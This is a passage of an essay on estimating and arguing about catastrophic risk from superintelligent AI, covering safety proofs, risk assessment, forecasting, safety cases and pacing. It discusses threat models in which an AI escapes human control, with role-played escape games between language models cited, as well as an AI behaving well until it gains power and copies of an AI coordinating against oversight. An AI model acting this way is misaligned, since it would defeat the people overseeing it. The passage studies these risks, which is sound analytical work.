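Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a very dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require it to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. But the proof has to cover every plan the AI might try, while the AI needs only one that works. People must also be able to check the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. They suggest proving safety for every way people might respond, which avoids having to predict what people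 will do. But some possible responses to almost any powerful technology are disastrous, so the proof would often fail.

Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to build such models even where they cannot support a proof.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a weaker alternative called "Scientist AI". It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action violates any plausible reading of the specification, and reject risky actions. Developers would need evidence that its estimates stay accurate for plans more complex than any they had checked.

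The British research agency ARIA has backed work on guarantees with £59 million but has changed the programme's aim. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind verified "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. AI agents can increasingly produce the proofs, but Ammann expects trust to then depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

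### Limits on energy, computing and access

The Los Alamos physicists did not need to know how nitrogen nuclei react, because even the largest possible energy gain was smaller than the loss. A similar bounding argument for AI would identify something that every catastrophe requires and show that the system cannot get enough of it.

Energy is a poor candidate for a limit on what a superintelligence could do. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. The AI also doesn't have to supply the energy for the harm it causes. A burning atmosphere would have to produce the heat that keeps it burning, but a forged message could start a war, and a pathogen makes its own copies.

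A limit on computing power would help if researchers knew the smallest amount that a dangerous AI needs. Some have estimated how much human-level AI needs by assuming that it performs about as many computations as a brain. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid forecasts. Better algorithms could also lower the requirement after a limit is in place.

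Limits on access can work for narrow tools. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science that can do nothing except submit proofs to a checking program. Such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it. But an AI that runs companies or designs medicines needs wider access, and people will act on results that no simple program can check.

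To copy the Los Alamos argument, developers would have to assume that the AI makes the most harmful possible use of its access. Nobody can show that this would fall short of a catastrophe for a superintelligence with money, an internet connection and people who follow its advice. Ruling out each known route to disaster is not enough either, because there may be others. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) introduces a talk about superintelligence with Castle Bravo, a bomb whose designers overlooked a lithium reaction. Unlike the lithium, an AI could actively look for gaps in its developers' model.

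### Evolution, institutions and dictators

Cosmic rays were good evidence about colliders because they had already produced nearly the same collisions many times, and evidence from dense stars addressed the main difference between those collisions and the ones in colliders. People have suggested several natural comparisons for superintelligence, but none provides evidence nearly as good.

| Comparison | What it suggests | Main differences from AI |
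|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | A mind can pursue goals other than those its training rewarded | Developers choose the training and can correct it |
| Companies and governments | People can control something more capable than any one of them | Institutions need people, who can refuse or resign |
| Dictators | Good behaviour without power may not last | Dictators have human motives, depend on followers and die |

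Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. This shows that a mind's goals can differ from what it was selected for, but not how often that happens. Evolution has produced only one species with advanced technology, and no developer was watching for the problem. Dog breeding is a more hopeful analogy, since people selected for friendly animals and mostly got them. But dogs never became more capable than their breeders, so they are poor evidence about superintelligence.

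There are many more examples of institutions and dictators, but their differences from AI are equally important. Laws, audits and elections restrain large organisations partly because organisations cannot act without their members. Copies of an AI could do the members' work, and the copies might all agree. The comparison with dictators may exaggerate the danger, because the struggle for power favours ambitious people, whereas developers try to select for helpful AI. It may also understate the danger, because an AI might need no army and would not grow old. Nobody knows how much weight to give each difference, so we cannot derive a probability from the record of dictators.

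*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats a list of engineering comparisons. Rockets undergo strong forces that don't occur in less extreme machines, some parts of a space probe must work the first time, and cryptographers have to expect attackers to search for every flaw. These comparisons help us decide which failures to look for. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that we can draw qualitative lessons, but not probabilities, from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents.

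### Putting numbers on the risk

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the odds of harm with methods used for nuclear reactors and spaceflight. Assessors list an AI's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backward from possible harms to their causes. For each route to harm, they estimate likelihood and severity in bands, often spanning a factor of ten, and record their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results in a report card.

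They use bands because the usual data do not exist. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI may fail in new ways that no one has diagrammed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

The bands reflect uncertainty better than a precise figure would, but they can be too wide to settle a decision. If a catastrophe requires three steps, and assessors put the chance of each, given the one before, between 1% and 10%, the combined probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000. If society would accept a risk of one in 100,000, that estimate does not show whether to go ahead. As with reactors, the method is probably better at finding neglected dangers than at estimating the overall probability of catastrophe.

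Engels and colleagues, who ran the four oversight games, want to estimate the Compton constant, their name for the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025) that companies must calculate this probability, not just say "we feel good about it". His own figure was 90%, close to the failure rates in three of the four games.

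The name is unfortunate, since Compton's number probably did not come from a calculation. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give another version of the figure, three in 100,000.

The games are also far from realistic. In one, a language model plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, and another model narrates and decides whether the escape succeeds. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and want others to repeat the work in more realistic settings. Until then, the 90% figure applies to games between models, not to control over a superintelligence.

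They also point out that the risk recurs if developers keep building new systems. If each has a probability *p* of permanently escaping control, and a new one arrives after every interval τ, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

τ · ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Risk per system | One system a year | One every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 17 years |
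| 0.1% | 693 years | 173 years |

A low risk per system is therefore not enough if the systems come quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any such probability of extinction. They see three ways to justify a forecast. The first is to use similar past events, but they think human extinction through AI has none. The second is to use a theory, as with asteroid impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 0.38%.

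A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate, because scoring rules barely penalise overstating such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

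Later results from the same tournament partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) that accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to people's views on extinction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that anyone who uses these numbers should prefer the forecasting specialists to the AI experts. On four questions about AI progress, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The specialists had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. These results remove much of the reason for preferring the specialists' lower estimate of extinction risk, though they do not show that the experts are right about it.

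Defenders of forecasting reply that people who reject probabilities still make predictions, only in vaguer words. Numbers at least show where two people disagree and how far new evidence should move them. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that if the risk can't be estimated, we also can't be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would increase that risk.

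The dispute is largely about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor want those who would restrict AI to justify their estimates, arguing that governments should not limit freedom on the basis of speculation. Dalrymple and colleagues would make developers of sufficiently dangerous AI show that it is safe, as aircraft manufacturers must. Under this rule, the lack of a reliable estimate counts against building the system. This rule seems more suitable when a failure would kill people who never agreed to the risk, though regulators still need some evidence to decide which systems it covers.

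### What a safety case would have to show

Developers can meet such a burden with a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain its three elements in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent". Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as the failure of 50 testers to get that help. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, in this case the reasons why other people would do no better than the testers. A careful author also lists doubts, such as that real criminals may have more time than the testers, and either answers them or weakens the claim.

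In 2024, Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues separately proposed safety cases for advanced AI, pointing to their use in other industries. Both groups included arguments that an AI is unable to cause a given harm. Clymer and colleagues also considered arguments that a capable AI is trustworthy, the kind a safety case for a superintelligence would need. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

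Two papers from 2026 revise this early work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that it focuses mostly on justifying the release of a finished model. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft safety, for example, depends on careful engineering choices throughout development as well as on successful test flights. An AI developer might similarly leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or reject a design whose reasoning would be harder to read. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case written at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

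They also criticise Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The inventors of the risk case had meant it to replace the safety case, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had rejected the idea. The suggestion still has merit, because CERN's review of the Large Hadron Collider would have been more convincing if an independent team had argued that the collider was dangerous.

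Lee and colleagues focus on what makes AI different. Developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, often have no correct answers to test it against, and may depend on another company's model that changes without notice. Lee and colleagues offer templates for such cases, including arguments that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. That comparison is reasonable for their case study, software that evaluates government tenders, but it does not work for the first superintelligence, which has no predecessor with a safe record.

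The table sketches a case for the claim that a particular superintelligence will not cause a catastrophe, without relying on containment.

| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers defined harms, uses and conditions | A written specification | Partial |
| Developers have found every serious route to catastrophe | Hazard analysis, outside review | None for completeness |
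| The AI has no goals that would lead it to take one | Behaviour in tests, inspection of its internal activity | Weak, and only from lesser models |
| It would behave the same way with real power | A tested theory of how its goals respond to power | None |
| This remains true as it learns, changes or builds successors | Proof, or a law that has predicted earlier changes | None |
| People would detect an error in time to correct it | Monitoring, rehearsed shutdowns | Partial for today's AI, none for a superintelligence |

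The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps, because developers could not argue, as they can for a weaker model, that the AI lacks the ability to do serious harm. The last step could make up for some errors in the others, but only while developers can still make corrections.

Better tests could strengthen the third step without strengthening the fourth. Even if researchers found support for all six steps, and each independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have only a 74% chance. A safety case keeps good evidence for one step from hiding a lack of evidence for another, though it does not fill the gaps. Greenblatt thinks the format encourages bad reasoning and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. The warning is fair, because the author of a safety case wants to release the product.

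### Deciding without an adequate argument

If developers cannot complete such a case, they could release the system in stages, starting with a few users, looking for problems, and expanding its use only if it meets conditions they set beforehand. This works well for fairly common, survivable faults but reveals little about rare ones. After a million uses without a serious failure, the rule of three still allows a rate of three failures per million, or 3,000 a day at a billion daily uses. Staged release also doesn't help with an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to take over.

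Waiting periods give people time to study one system before it helps to build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on risks could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposals as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and general pacing of development. Anthropic also adopted a short version of the speed limit as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future AI more capable.

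Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a much longer legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The philosophical objection to all these periods is that time alone proves little. Fourteen days without an incident rule out only daily failure rates above about 19%, and 90 days rule out only those above about 3%. A wait is valuable if evaluators use it to run tests that could stop the next step, and if the company has agreed in advance which results would stop it.

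In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days in total, and even waiting 90 days for each would add less than 18 months. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver has to stop rather than just slow down. The comparison assumes that developers would get no useful warning of danger. If they did get one, slowing down would give them more time to react.

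The remaining option is not to build the system. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, values its benefits and believes that developers can make it safe. If Anthropic came to believe that they could not, he writes, "we would stop". A safety case would require developers to show that the system is safe before they proceed, whereas Amodei's position lets them proceed until someone shows that safety is impossible.

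Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot achieve this alone. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. A country in that position might build a superintelligence without an adequate safety case because it feared a rival's superintelligence more than its own.
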